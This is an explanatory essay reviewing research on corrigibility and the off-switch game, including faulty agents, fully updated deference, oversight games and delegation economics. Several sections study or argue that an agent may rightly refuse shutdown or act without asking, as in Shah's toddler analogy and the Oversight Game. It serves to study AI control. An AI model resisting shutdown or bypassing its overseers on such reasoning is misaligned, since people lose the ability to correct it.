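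Suppose a woman tells a self-driving car which of two routes to take each morning, and she picks the one that suits her better nine times out of ten. If the car always obeys, she gets the better route on 90 percent of mornings. Once the car has learned exactly what she cares about, it takes the better route every morning, which means disobeying one order in ten. If the better route is worth 1 and the other 0, the car's autonomy advantage, its average gain over always obeying, is 0.1.

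These results assume that the robot's model of the human is correct. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose models had too many or too few of the features that might matter to the human. Extra, irrelevant features made a robot more obedient than one with the correct model, and it still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Missing features made a robot less obedient than it should have been, and it could do worse than one that always obeyed, a loss they call "rebellion regret".

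In the car example, suppose the woman is afraid of tunnels, but the car's model includes only time and fuel. If her fear determines the better route on 30 percent of mornings, and the car chooses the wrong route on all of them, she gets the better route only 70 percent of the time. The car's autonomy advantage is now −0.2. The car treats her orders to avoid the tunnel as the kind of mistake it has learned to correct.

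Milli and colleagues suggest two precautions. The first is to use a simpler estimate of the human's preferences, which ignores the robot's prior and picks whichever preferences make her orders so far most probable. A robot that uses it is at least as likely to follow her first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of her preferences, while a Bayesian robot with a bad enough prior can reject even a sensible first order. The second is a trial period in which the robot always obeys and checks whether its model would have led it to follow first orders. If it often would not have, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, a trial period of ten orders improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and didn't hurt the others.

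### Carey's faulty agents

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) built small games in which the agent's model contains a programming error. The agent chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a gamble. The gamble is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, who knows which it is and advises the agent. There is a 10 percent chance that the agent's code has a plus sign instead of a minus sign, in which case the agent thinks a gamble worth −50 is worth 54. The agent doesn't know that such an error is possible.

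A faulty agent takes the gamble whatever the human says. Five percent of the time, the agent is faulty and the gamble is bad, which lowers the human's expected result by 2.5. The other cases raise it by at most 2, so her expected result is negative. Carey then adds a shutdown command and asks whether any set of orders would give the human a positive expected result.

| Design of the agent | What a faulty agent does if the gamble is bad | Human's best expected result |
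|---|---|---|
| Decides for itself whether to obey the command | Ignores it | Negative |
| Has a hard-coded rule to obey it | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Has the rule, but can avoid the situation where the command works | Avoids it | Negative |
| Can avoid it, but gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as a working agent also does | 0 |

Carey also tries giving the agent a reward exactly equal to what it expects to lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the command leaves the agent slightly worse off overall, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit, such as spare parts from the shutdown button.

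Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to these agents because it assumes that the agent has the right probabilities given what it has observed. A faulty agent can be certain about the human's preferences, in the sense that it knows which kind of gamble she faces, and still get their value backwards in a way that more evidence won't correct.

Carey also found a case in which the trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed fails. Suppose the human always picks the better of two actions, but the agent's model treats them as one action. The agent correctly predicts every time that she will choose this single action, so it passes the trial. It then takes the worse of the two actions forever, which means it never shuts down if shutting down was the better one.

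Carey chose the error rate and the payoffs by hand, so these games show what can go wrong but not how often. They show that people can't rely on the agent's uncertainty to protect them from mistakes in the part of the agent that handles uncertainty. Carey would prefer a small, separate shutdown module that engineers could verify and that would work even if much of the rest of the system was wrong.

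### Should a well-informed agent obey?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doesn't see a problem with an agent that stops deferring because it has learned what people want. Parents who care about their toddler don't kill themselves when the toddler, in a tantrum, wishes they were dead. Similarly, an agent helps a person by refusing her shutdown order if it knows that obeying would be bad for her by her own standards. In the three-function example, if one of the functions is right and the agent's other estimates are accurate, people get 0.95 from the agent that resists and 0.70 from the one that obeys.

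Shah also thinks that a correctly designed agent would be very patient before it settled on a goal. If it had a billion years, a thousand years of study would take a millionth of its time. The study would be worthwhile if it had more than a one in a million chance of doubling the value of everything that followed.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives another reason to doubt that a capable agent would resist shutdown. One of the agent's goals may be to respect human preferences, and staying on might conflict with that goal even if it helps with others. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the disgusting thing he has found on a walk, but he drops it when asked. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running unless someone asks it to stop. If it cares about the request itself, it still has a reason to comply after it has learned everything else. Yudkowsky's argument is about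 agents that treat the request only as evidence about what people want.

Thorstad adds that an existential catastrophe would hinder many goals, including any that involve human welfare, so an agent with such a goal has a reason to accept shutdown if it is about to cause one. This is reassuring only if the agent would recognise the catastrophe, and Carey's faulty agent would not, because it thinks it is about to do something wonderful.

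Shah accepts this limitation. His defense assumes that the agent's designers specified without error both the range of possible goals and how human behavior relates to those goals, and he says nobody knows how to do that. He also worries that small errors in either could be disastrous, although he doubts an agent would easily miss the abundant evidence that people don't want to be murdered.

His main reason for not working on assistance games is that they need explicit probabilities over a huge range of goals, and he expects deep learning to produce very capable AI before there are good techniques for this. There has been some progress since then. *The Oversight Game* (2025) calls AssistanceZero the first scalable approach to solving assistance games, but AssistanceZero was demonstrated in Minecraft, where listing the possible goals is much easier than it is for human life.

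### Does the prior contain the truth?

Russell replies to Yudkowsky that the paperclip example is unfairly constructed, because an agent could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given zero probability to everything else people might want. An agent with a broad prior would move gradually towards the truth, acting cautiously and asking permission in the meantime. Russell also thinks that a small error in the prior would be tolerable. If the closest available function gave people 99.9 percent of what the right one would, they would still do far better than they could on their own.

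Yudkowsky replies that an agent stops listening once it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, which can happen before it is certain. He believes that any rule for learning human values that people currently know how to write would, by then, have settled on something far from what people value. He agrees that an AI with a perfect rule would do what people wanted. But the AI still wouldn't let anyone edit the rule, so a programmer who had left out one line of code couldn't add it later.

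Astral Codex Ten concludes that Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky is right if this could happen, and Russell is right if it couldn't.

In the three-function example, the better choice of agent depends on how likely it is that all three functions are wrong and how badly resistance then turns out. Let *m* be the probability that all three are wrong. The agent assigns this possibility zero probability, but the people deciding whether to build it should take it into account. Suppose an agent that shuts down gives them 0.7, while one that resists gives them an average of 0.95 if the right function is among the three and *x* if it isn't. Their expected score from the agent that resists is then 0.95(1 − *m*) + *mx*. If *x* is 0, they are better off with the agent that shuts down once *m*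 is above about 26 percent. If *x* is −10, the threshold is about 2.3 percent. If *x* is 0.999, as in Russell's case of a nearly correct function, they should prefer the agent that resists whatever *m* is.

An agent that has to act early also needs a prior that gives the truth enough probability, not just one that includes it. The robot in Lazarski and Fisac's block game gave the right shape some probability, but too little for the person's one move to change the robot's conclusion.

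*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether a prior of this kind could contain the truth. An assistance game assumes that a person has a utility function and leaves the agent uncertain only about which one. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some human values are incommensurable, meaning they can't be ranked on a common scale. If he was right, a true utility function doesn't exist, so a broader prior over utility functions won't help.

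*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to an agent that assumes she can rank everything. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and the agent will attribute this to error. Since an agent defers less to people it thinks make mistakes, it could start overruling her because its model can't represent her preferences. The paper proposes letting the agent represent options as incomparable. That fixes this particular mistake, but designers have to know about the mistake before they can apply the fix.

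### Death in Damascus

Yudkowsky thinks lasting deference would need an agent that believes its own reasoning is flawed in a way it can't repair by reasoning further. Such a belief is hard to describe. Suppose the agent has narrowed its options to two utility functions and favours the first. Its programmers try to shut it down, and it accepts that when they do this, the function it favours is wrong nine times out of ten. An ordinary agent would switch to the second function and expect to be right nine times out of ten.

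The agent will prefer shutdown only if it doubts the second function too, along with anything else it might conclude after taking that doubt into account. It must also believe that the humans would do better by the true standard, and take their attempt to shut it down as evidence that both the doubt and the belief are warranted. If it expects a score of 0.1 from acting on any conclusion it might reach and 0.7 from leaving things to the humans, it will shut down.

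Yudkowsky compares this with Death in Damascus, a problem in decision theory. A man must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and only one of the two cities will be safe for him. Death, an excellent predictor, has told him that he will choose the wrong one. Whichever city he chooses, he then has reason to think that he would be safe in the other. Knowing about the prediction doesn't help him, because Death has already taken that into account.

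Unlike the man, the agent has a way out, because it can shut down. But the man has reason to distrust every choice he makes, because Death predicted it. Designers would have to give the agent a comparable reason to distrust all its conclusions about human values when people try to stop it, without making it too doubtful to be useful the rest of the time. Some non-standard decision theories can represent the man's situation, and Yudkowsky thinks they might be a starting point, but he isn't sure any of them yields reasoning that could be adapted for an AI.

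## What changes when each side knows things the other does not?

In the off-switch game, the human has all the agent's information and also knows her own goals. But a program that has read a whole codebase, or a robot with sensors its operator lacks, has private information, meaning something that one player has observed and the other hasn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave both players private information and found that an agent can then have a reason to bypass a human who never errs, even if their goals are identical.

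### The File Deletion Game

The agent has the same three moves as in the original game, but each player first observes part of the state of the world, and it is possible that neither knows enough to work out what the action is worth. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies with the highest expected payoff for the two players together.

In their main example, a user wants an agent to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The agent has some code that works on only one of the versions. It is equally likely to be legacy code, for 1.0, or modern code, for 2.0, and only the agent knows which. The payoffs from running the code are:

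| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the old system, while legacy code on the new system only fails to delete the files. If nobody runs the code, the payoff is 0.

If the agent always waits, the user has to decide from the version alone. On 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she presses the switch. On 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she lets the code run. The four cases are equally likely, so the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

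The agent can do better by running legacy code at once and waiting only when the code is modern. The expected payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. The user follows the same rule in both cases, pressing the switch on 1.0 and letting the code run on 2.0. On both versions, this rule is right for modern code and wrong for legacy code, so the agent should consult her only about modern code. When she has version 1.0 and the code is legacy, the agent runs code that she would have stopped, and she gains 3.

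None of the earlier explanations for a failure to defer applies here, because the user is rational, asking carries no penalty, the agent's probabilities are correct and there is only one round.

Garber and colleagues argue that this behavior can be a concern even though it maximises the user's payoff, because the payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about. If she also cares about being asked, for example, she might accept an agent that always waits, even though this lowers her payoff by 0.75 per decision. A designer can use the model to calculate that loss.

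### Who should decide?

Garber and colleagues call a player's observations *redundant* if they reveal nothing about the state beyond what the other player's observations reveal. They prove two results:

- If the agent's observations are redundant, some best pair of policies has the agent always wait.
- If the human's observations are redundant, some best pair has the agent never wait.

The original off-switch game is an example of the first result, because the human there has seen everything the agent has seen. The agent can safely defer to her as long as she knows at least as much as it does, even if she doesn't know everything about the world.

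In the second result, the agent has observed everything the human has, including her preferences, so it has no need to consult her. This is the one-round counterpart of the problem of fully updated deference.

If the agent can tell the human everything it has observed, the human then knows as much as the agent does, and the agent can always wait. In the File Deletion Game, the agent would only need to send the word "legacy" or "modern". The user would then run the code only on the matching version, for an expected payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If instead the user can tell the agent everything she has observed, the agent never needs to wait.

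### More information, less waiting

These results suggest that an agent would defer more if the human knew more or the agent knew less. Garber and colleagues show that either change can make the agent defer less.

In a second version of the game, the user's system is equally likely to be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the agent's code is equally likely to be type A or type B.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
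| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the agent should always wait. She lets the code run on version 2.0 and stops it otherwise, for an expected payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If she can see the whole number, the agent should run type A code at once and wait only with type B. She then stops type B code on version 1.0, where running it would have a payoff of −5, and lets it run on the other two versions. The expected payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6, or about 1.33.

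The extra digit would have helped her even if the agent had kept waiting every time. She would have stopped the code on 1.0 and let it run on the other versions, for a payoff of 7/6, or about 1.17. So the agent stops consulting her about type A code to gain only a further 0.17.

In a third example, an agent fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. If the agent can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it should go ahead without asking only when there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it should go ahead in both cases. The agent with worse information therefore asks less often and sometimes interferes with an expert who would have been better off without it.

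According to Garber and colleagues, information affects deference indirectly. The two players want to run the code only in the states where it helps, but what they can observe limits which sets of states they can pick out. When either player learns more, new sets become possible, and the best of these may require more waiting or less. The best achievable payoff never falls with the added information.

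### Why a little communication can reduce deference

The same thing can happen when the agent gains a way to send messages. Suppose an agent is about to install an update on one of four machines. Only the agent knows whether the update is X, Y or Z, and only the user knows which machine it is for. All twelve combinations are equally likely.

| | Update X | Update Y | Update Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
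| Machine 2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| Machine 3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| Machine 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

The numbers come from a proof by Garber and colleagues, rescaled and with one changed. (Their payoff for the third machine and third update corresponds to +1 here, and with that value an agent that always waits does just as well as the one they describe. A value of +1.5 breaks the tie.)

With no messages, the agent should always wait. The user allows the installation only on machine 4, which gives an expected payoff of 30/12 = 2.5.

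Suppose the agent can attach one of two labels to its request. It should use one label for X and the other for Y, and install Z without asking. The user can then allow X on machines 1 and 4 and Y on machines 2 and 4, which raises the expected payoff to 39.5/12, or about 3.29. If the agent always waited, the highest expected payoff with two labels would be 39/12, or 3.25.

The best way to handle update Z depends on how many labels the agent has. If the agent installs Z without asking, the four Z cases add up to −1 − 1 + 1.5 + 10 = 9.5. With no labels, waiting is better, because the user allows the installation only on machine 4 and the total is 10. With two labels, Z has to share one with X or Y. If Z shares with X, a user with machine 1 will also allow the installation, because she might gain 5 and can lose only 1. The four Z cases then add up to −1 + 10 = 9, so the agent does better to install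 Z without asking and keep the labels for X and Y, which are dangerous to confuse.

With a third label, the agent can name every update, so always waiting is best again, at 41.5/12, or about 3.46. Deference therefore falls when the agent gets its second label and recovers when it gets its third.

The agent can go from always waiting to hardly ever waiting if X and Y are very rare but have proportionally higher stakes, because the comparison comes out the same. However, with two labels, an agent that always waits loses only about 0.04 compared with the best policy, so a designer could require it to wait without losing much. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

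The paper also considers a user who ignores what the agent's choice to wait reveals. It treats this user as more realistic, because people in experiments who can't coordinate beforehand tend to reason only a step or two about the other player, and because finding the best pair of policies is computationally hard in general. The surprising effects of information on waiting persist with such a user. Giving her better information can now also lower the expected payoff, so the agent could have a reason to keep her less informed.

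### Playing, asking, trusting and overseeing

Garber and colleagues assume a single round in which asking carries no penalty. William Overman and Mohsen Bayati drop both assumptions in *The Oversight Game*. They add a control layer around a trained agent whose behavior is fixed. At each step, the trained agent proposes an action. The controlled agent then chooses whether to *play* or *ask*, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to *trust* or *oversee*.

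| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | Proposal goes ahead | Proposal goes ahead |
| Agent asks | Proposal goes ahead | Human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

The human can't stop an agent that decides to act ("play") instead of asking. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

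Their main theorem gives conditions under which the agent can't gain by playing instead of asking at the human's expense. The first condition is that the game is a Markov potential game. In such a game, the value that each player expects can be split into two parts:

*V*(agent) = Φ + *A*

*V*(human) = Φ + *B*

Both players' policies affect the shared part, Φ, but the agent's policy doesn't affect *A* and the human's doesn't affect *B*. The second condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that *B* never falls when the agent switches from asking to playing.

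Suppose the agent gains 3 by playing at a step where it used to ask. The agent can't have changed *A*, so Φ must have risen by 3. If this also spares the human an interruption that lowered her payoff by 1, *B* rises by 1 and she gains 4. Suppose instead that being asked used to teach her something worth 5 to her and nothing to the agent. Then *B* falls by 5, and she loses 2 while the agent gains 3. The ask-burden assumption rules out cases like this.

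The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward. The theorem is then trivial, since any gain for the agent is by definition a gain for the human. Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as a specification for designers to meet, so the hard part is writing the reward. Their reward contains only penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. It doesn't require a full account of what people value, but someone still has to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation.

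Overman and Bayati also prove weaker guarantees for rewards that differ slightly. If each player's reward is within κ of a shared reward at every step, a switch to playing that benefits the agent leaves the human worse off by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight given to each step relative to the one before. This limit is loose when γ is close to 1. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it is 40, compared with a penalty of 50 for an unsafe action in one of their experiments.

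A shared reward also doesn't guarantee that the players will coordinate. In that experiment, asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each. If the proposed action is certain to be unsafe, the shared payoffs for one step are:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The best outcome by far comes when the agent asks and the human oversees. But if the human always trusts, the agent only incurs a penalty of 0.1 by asking, and if the agent always plays, the human only incurs a penalty of 0.1 by overseeing, so neither can improve matters alone. With these numbers the trap is easy to escape, because asking is worthwhile if the human oversees more than 0.2 percent of the time. It would be harder to escape if the penalty for asking were larger or the harm were smaller. Overman and Bayati prove that if any safe pair of policies exists, there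 is one with the least possible oversight, and that neither player can reduce its own penalties by deviating from it alone without risking an unsafe action. They don't prove that two players who learn separately will find this pair.

### Two tests of the Oversight Game

In their first experiment, Overman and Bayati trained an agent to reach a goal quickly in a small simulated grid, then put lava on its route in three places. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the way, so her corrections were random safe moves. At first, the agent asked for guidance about half the time, and the human oversaw it about as often. The violations stopped within 2,500 rounds of training, and by the end the agent was asking and the human was overseeing on about 28 percent of steps.

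The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email or payment services and the user's instructions leave something out. In one, the user asks for a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to buy or how much. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters, one as the agent and one as the human, and tested them on 30 scenarios they hadn't trained on. Over ten runs, the averages were:

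| | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| "Human" oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

These results show that two models can learn to coordinate without exchanging messages. They aren't evidence about human overseers, since no person took part. The scenarios also guaranteed that asking and overseeing together would avoid the harm, whereas a real overseer might approve the wrong trade.

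### When does asking pay?

Overman and Bayati describe the Oversight Game as a generalisation of the off-switch game, but the two games differ in what the players know. Both players in the Oversight Game see the same state, while the agent in the off-switch game waits because the human knows something it doesn't. The agent's choices do match when the Oversight Game has one round, no costs and a human who can only approve the proposal or shut the agent down. In that case, asking corresponds to waiting, and playing corresponds to acting at once.

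*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives both sides private information. The human knows what she values, and the agent knows how good its proposal is. To get exact answers, Tong models their interaction as a *contextual bandit*, a decision problem in which each round presents a new situation and the chosen action doesn't affect which situations come later.

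The off-switch game is then the special case with one round, no costs and only one possible quality of proposal, so that the human's values are the only unknown. (Tong's text fixes the human's values instead, which looks like a slip, because it would leave the agent with nothing to learn from her.)

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot can sense whether the shelf bracket has partly collapsed, but the operator can't see this. To an operator who cares about accidents, the retrieval is worth +430 on average if the bracket is sound and −840 if it isn't. The probability of a bad bracket is 0.3. The robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to having this kind of operator and 0.5 to having one who would accept the retrieval either way. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and overseeing carries none.

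Suppose both players understand that the robot asks only if the bracket is bad. The cautious operator will then stop every retrieval the robot asks about, which avoids a loss of 840. The other operator will let the retrieval go ahead, so the robot will have paid 100 for nothing. If *b* is the probability of having the cautious operator, asking about a bad bracket pays when

*b* > (cost of asking) / (harm avoided − cost of overseeing).

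Here the threshold is 100/840, or about 0.12, so the robot should ask. The probability of a bad bracket doesn't appear in the formula because the robot already knows the bracket's state when it decides.

Suppose the operator doesn't treat the robot's request as evidence of danger. She calculates that the retrieval is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 on average, so she trusts the robot. The robot expects this and doesn't ask, because asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision. This is the same trap as in the Oversight Game, but here it arises because the operator misunderstands the request.

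| For the cautious operator | Bracket sound | Bracket bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She understands that a request means danger | 430 | −100 | 271 |
| She ignores what a request means | 430 | −840 | 49 |

An operator who ignores the meaning of requests oversees only if she thinks the probability of a bad bracket is above 430/1,270, or about 0.34. If that probability rose to 0.35, she would start overseeing and the robot would start asking. Her average payoff would rise from 49 to about 245, even though bad brackets would be more common. The failure therefore affects robots that are usually safe, whose operators have good reason to trust them in general.

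Tong suggests designing the interface so that requests are credible, or rare enough to be informative. This qualifies the advice of Benavoli and colleagues not to penalise messages, because an operator learns nothing about a particular shelf from a robot that asks about every shelf.

### Learning over repeated rounds

If the same hazard persists, the operator can learn about it from accidents. In the warehouse, a bad bracket causes a visible accident 90 percent of the time and a sound one never does, so she learns quickly, though each accident is expensive. Learning is slower when the signs are ambiguous. Suppose a minor fault appears in 40 percent of harmful retrievals and 20 percent of harmless ones, and the operator initially gives the hazard a probability of 0.05. If that probability must still reach 0.34 before she oversees, Tong's formula implies that this will take about 22 to 28 harmful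 retrievals on average.

The robot can shorten this by asking even when it expects the operator to ignore the request. Tong considers an operator who acts on a request only from the next round onwards. The robot loses 100 now by asking and still causes the accident, but the operator then knows about the hazard. Asking is better than never asking if *b* is above the earlier threshold divided by the discount factor, or about 0.13 if the factor is 0.9. Tong doesn't compare asking with waiting for the operator to learn from accidents, and the best policy over many rounds is still unknown.

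The models differ in what they assume about the two players:

| Model | Private information | Cost of asking | Rounds | The human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original off-switch game | Human only | None | One | Rational, or makes random errors |
| Garber and colleagues | Both players | None | One | Rational, or ignores what waiting reveals |
| *The Oversight Game* | Neither | Costs for asking and overseeing | Many | Learns by trial and error from her reward |
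| Tong | Both players | Costs for asking and overseeing | One, with partial results for many | Rational, or ignores what a request means |

### Several agents

All these models have one agent and one human, whose goals are the same or nearly the same. But agents that work for different people may have conflicting goals. Potential games can have any number of players, and Overman and Bayati conjecture that it would be desirable for AI agents to be in such a game with the people around them. Dable-Heath and colleagues (2025) study games between two agents, each of which can always ask a human for supervision. In some of these games the agents share payoffs, and in others one agent has to defend itself against the other.

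An example shows why a second agent matters. Two agents are each deciding whether to buy the last ticket to a concert for their owner. The ticket is worth +10 to an owner who wants it and −10 to one who doesn't. Each agent believes with probability *p* that its owner wants the ticket, independently of the other. An agent can ask its owner and get a reliable answer, but asking takes a minute, so an agent that buys at once gets the ticket before one that asks. If both try to buy at the same moment, one of them gets the ticket at random.

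| Expected payoff to each agent's owner | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents ask first | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| One buys at once, the other asks | 2 and 0 | 9 and 0 |
| Both buy at once | 1 | 4.5 |

An agent with no rival would ask its owner before buying, both when it is 60 percent sure and when it is 95 percent sure, like the agent with the photographs when the owner never errs. With a rival, an agent that is 60 percent sure should ask only if it expects the other agent to ask too. An agent that is 95 percent sure should buy at once whatever the other does, even though both owners would be better off if both agents asked. An owner who wants her agent to ask first therefore risks losing the ticket unless the other owner requires the same.

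## When should a person hand a decision to a machine?

In the games so far, the human has made the decision unless the agent bypassed her. She could instead tell the agent to decide for itself, as Ruth would if she told Karl to use his own judgement about the tomatoes. Economists worked out when delegating makes sense by studying bosses and employees.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. A boss with formal authority can always overrule her subordinate. But if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants, she will approve whatever he proposes, so he has real authority.

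In their model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects or none. At first the projects look alike to both of them, and some are so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. Each can make an effort to find out what the projects are worth. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and whoever fails learns nothing. The boss's favourite project is worth *B* to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well his interests fit hers.

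If the boss keeps formal authority, she picks her favourite when she is informed and accepts his proposal when only he is. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she expects

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

If she gives him formal authority, he picks his favourite whenever he is informed, and her expected payoff is *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*. She loses control over the choice, but he has more reason to learn about the projects because she can't overrule him.

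Suppose the owner of a bookshop and her manager are choosing a novel for a Christmas promotion. Her favourite would earn the shop £10,000 and his would earn £9,000. He values promoting his own favourite at 10 and hers at 2, and the effort of learning about the novels with probability *e* lowers his payoff by 5*e*². She learns about them half the time whatever happens. If she can overrule him, his best choice is *e* = 0.5. If the decision is his, it is *e* = 0.9.

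If she keeps the decision, the shop's expected earnings are 0.5 × £10,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 × £9,000 = £7,250. If she hands it over, they are 0.9 × £9,000 + 0.1 × 0.5 × £10,000 = £8,600, so she should. She should keep it if his favourite earned less than about £6,900.

Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that give a subordinate more real authority while the boss keeps formal authority. The boss may be overloaded, the decision may be urgent, or several superiors may have to agree before anyone can intervene. By the same reasoning, a person who has to approve a thousand of a machine's proposals a day has formal authority over it but little real authority.

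### An employee or an AI

An employer who hands decisions to a machine still has to motivate the people who work with it. The economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans studied an employer who can give authority either to an employee or to an AI. The AI's choices may fit her interests better, but she also needs the employee to make the effort to learn about the options. They found that an employer who wants this effort is more likely to give the employee authority. She will also invest less in making the AI reliable, and may adopt a biased one.

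Suppose an AI replaces the bookshop owner's research and identifies her favourite novel with some probability. She can let the AI decide whenever it has an answer and use the manager's choice otherwise, or let the manager decide and use the AI's choice when he has no answer.

| Probability that the AI finds the owner's favourite | Expected profit if the AI has authority | Expected profit if the manager has authority |
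|---|---|---|
| 10% | £8,290 | £8,840 |
| 50% | £7,250 | £8,600 |
| 90% | £9,090 | £9,000 |

Improving the AI's reliability from 10 to 50 percent lowers the shop's profit under both arrangements because the manager does less research. If the AI has authority, his chance of learning about the novels falls from 90 to 50 percent. An AI that is 90 percent reliable makes up for his lost effort.

A manager with authority also works harder if he dislikes what the AI would choose. If he valued the 50 percent AI's choice at 8 instead of 2, he would learn about the novels only 60 percent of the time, and expected profit would fall from £8,600 to £7,400. An AI that shares his tastes can therefore be worse for the owner than one that doesn't.

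### Delegating or asking for advice

If a subordinate already knows the right answer, his boss could ask him for it and still make the decision herself. Wouter Dessein compared this with delegation in 2002. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) credits him with showing how the best arrangement depends on how closely the boss and subordinate are aligned.

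Suppose a homeowner has to decide how much to spend on insulation. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £10,000. Her contractor knows the right amount but would like her to spend £1,000 more than that. She can't check what he says, and her loss is the square of her error in thousands of pounds.

If she delegates, he overspends by £1,000 and her loss is 1. If she asks for the exact figure and believes it, he will add £1,000. If she then subtracts £1,000, he will add £2,000, and so on. She therefore can't rely on exact advice. He can credibly tell her only whether the job is small or large, with the boundary at £3,000. She then spends £1,500 on a small job and £6,500 on a large one. At the boundary he would like to spend £4,000, which is equally far from both amounts, so he has no reason to lie.

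| How much the contractor wants to overspend | Loss if she delegates | Loss if she asks and then decides | Loss if she decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 1 | 3.1 | 8.3 |
| £2,000 | 4 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| £3,000 | 9 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Asking the contractor for advice is worse than delegating the decision until the conflict of interest is so large that the advice is useless. Dessein similarly concludes that, in general, a boss should delegate instead of asking for advice unless the conflict is large compared with her own uncertainty.

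This difficulty doesn't arise in the File Deletion Game, where the two players share a payoff and the user has no reason to doubt the agent's messages.

In both economic models, the boss knows how far the subordinate's interests differ from hers. Herrmann and colleagues think this is unrealistic for AI systems, so they assume the person is uncertain about both the machine's beliefs and its values.

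### Reflection and total trust

Suppose for now that the person and the expert want the same thing and differ only in their beliefs. The traditional rule for deferring to an expert is reflection. A person reflects an expert if she would adopt the expert's probabilities as her own upon learning them. For example, if she learns that a weather app gives rain a 70 percent chance, she does too.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deference Done Better* that this rule fails for a *modest* expert, one who isn't certain that her own opinion is the one to follow. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a two-state example, which can be told as a story about a cat with one of two infections, A or B. The right treatment is worth +1 and the wrong one −1. The cat's owner thinks the infections are equally likely. If the cat has A, the vet will be 80 percent confident of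 A, and if it has B, she will be 90 percent confident of B.

If the owner chooses alone, either treatment is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 to her. If she delegates, the vet gives the treatment that the vet thinks is more likely to be right. When the infection is A, the vet values treatment A at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and treatment B at −0.6. When it is B, the vet values treatment B at 0.8 and treatment A at −0.8. The vet chooses correctly in both cases, so delegating is worth 1 to the owner.

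But the owner doesn't reflect the vet, because the vet's opinion is a better guide than the vet realises. If the owner learned that the vet was 80 percent confident of A, she should become certain of A, since the vet would have been only 10 percent confident of it if the infection were B.

Under a common repair, the owner adopts the opinion the vet would have if the vet learned that hers was the expert opinion. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too weak. Another vet might always be 80 percent confident of the *wrong* infection. If she learned that hers was the expert opinion, she could work out which infection the cat had, so the owner satisfies the repaired rule even though delegating to this vet is worth −1.

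They propose total trust instead. A person totally trusts an expert if, whenever she learns that the expert expects a quantity to be at least *t*, she expects it to be at least *t* too. In symbols,

E_π[*X* | E(*X*) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*

for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*, where E_π is the person's expectation and E(*X*) is the expert's. The owner totally trusts the first vet. On learning that the vet is at least 80 percent confident of A, she becomes 100 percent confident, which is allowed.

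Dorst and colleagues prove that a person totally trusts an expert if and only if, for every possible decision, she expects delegating to the expert to be at least as good as any option she could pick herself. The result assumes a finite number of possible states of the world.

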